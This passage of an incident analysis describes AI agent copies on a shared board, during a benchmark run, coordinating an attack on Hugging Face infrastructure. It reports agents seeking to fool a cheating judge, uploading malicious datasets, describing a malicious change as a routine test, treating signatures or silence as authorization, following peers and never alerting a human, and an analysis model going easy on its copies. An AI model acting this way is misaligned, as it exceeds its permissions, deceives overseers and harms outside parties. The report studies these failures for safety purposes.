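### Which messages the agents believed

The agents didn't accept everything they read. When one agent predicted the next wave of restarts in the test environment from very little evidence, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. Several agents also reproduced a reported result before building on it.

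The agents were less careful with a belief that most of them shared. After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they concluded that an automated judge would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Many spent days looking for ways to fool this judge, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one. Over a thousand agents had a chance to question the belief, but they relied on the same paper and mostly had the same weights, so their agreement was weak evidence that it was true.

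Wijk and colleagues also noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. They suggest that similar models with similar tasks may share enough background to fill in the gaps. This makes communication between copies efficient, but the receiving agent may fill a gap with something the sender never meant.

Anyone on the board could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

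A valid signature showed that a message came from the agent that had published the key, but not that this agent was entitled to give orders, because no key was linked to OpenAI or a user. At least one agent still described an action as authorized because the request was signed, apparently without checking the signature. It confused authentication with authorization, which South distinguishes for identity systems.

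Agents could also treat silence as approval. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

### What the agents that held back said

Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused. It reasoned that another agent was probably uploading malicious datasets and that it should avoid this activity. Up to about 50 agents didn't join, but apart from the one that refused, they may have been busy with something else.

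A second agent had enough access to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to, because of the ethical risk, but carried on with the rest of the attack. A third asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the third agent dropped the idea. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that vetoed the email had also made the discovery that set off the main attack.

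The veto prevented some harm, but the agent had asked the wrong party. Other agents had no authority to let it contact a stranger, and if they had agreed, it might have treated their consent as permission.

More often, agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and continued. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of these agents did so. One thought that reporting wasn't its job, and another noted that there was no user to tell. A subagent in an ordinary tree can at least report to its parent, but it needs a way to reach the user directly if the parent is part of the problem.

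### Subagents in the investigation

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, often with large trees of subagents. Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, so some copies were reporting on the conduct of other copies.

Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as a routine test. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, and it suggested that the behaviour was less worrying because other agents on the board had approved it.

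The investigators found no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed one. They checked what they could against the original messages and transcripts. No other model did the same analysis, so they can't tell whether Sol was lenient because of shared weights. Most of the transcripts came from the internal model, so leniency towards copies could explain only part of the problem.

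### Did it matter that they were copies?

The incident shows that agents can take direction from a copy that has no authority over them. The evidence is fairly strong even if Sol misread some transcripts, because the board's records include the assignments and many of the replies.

It also shows that copies with different contexts can decide differently. A single refusal is weak evidence that context made the difference, since the random choice of words can also lead two copies to different decisions. The tasks discussed on the board are better evidence. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board. An agent's task therefore strongly affected whether it ended up there. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a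 factor of over 100 when it ran with the standing instructions and harness of OpenAI's public products.

The incident can't show whether agents deferred to each other *because* they were copies, since there was no comparison group, such as a similar board used by agents running on many unrelated models. The agents also had similar tasks and a common interest in beating the test, which might have led unrelated models to cooperate too, as Perrault and Wilder's results for Sol suggest.

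The two models on the board don't provide a proper comparison either. A search linked 1,196 transcripts to the board. Sol accounted for 122 of them, or about 10%, but only about 5% of the attackers. Sol may have joined the attack less readily, but the figures are rough and the two models were trained differently. Neither report compares how agents responded to messages from their own model with how they responded to messages from the other one.

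Agents with different weights could use each other's work. According to OpenAI, Sol agents used material from a board where most agents ran on the internal model. On July 19, agents running on another internal model found and used material that the earlier agents had left behind.

Experimenters could adapt the labelling test described earlier to a closed simulation of such a board. Half the agents would run on one company's model and half on another's, with the same tasks and budgets. Experimenters would plant identical assignments under the names of agents from each half.
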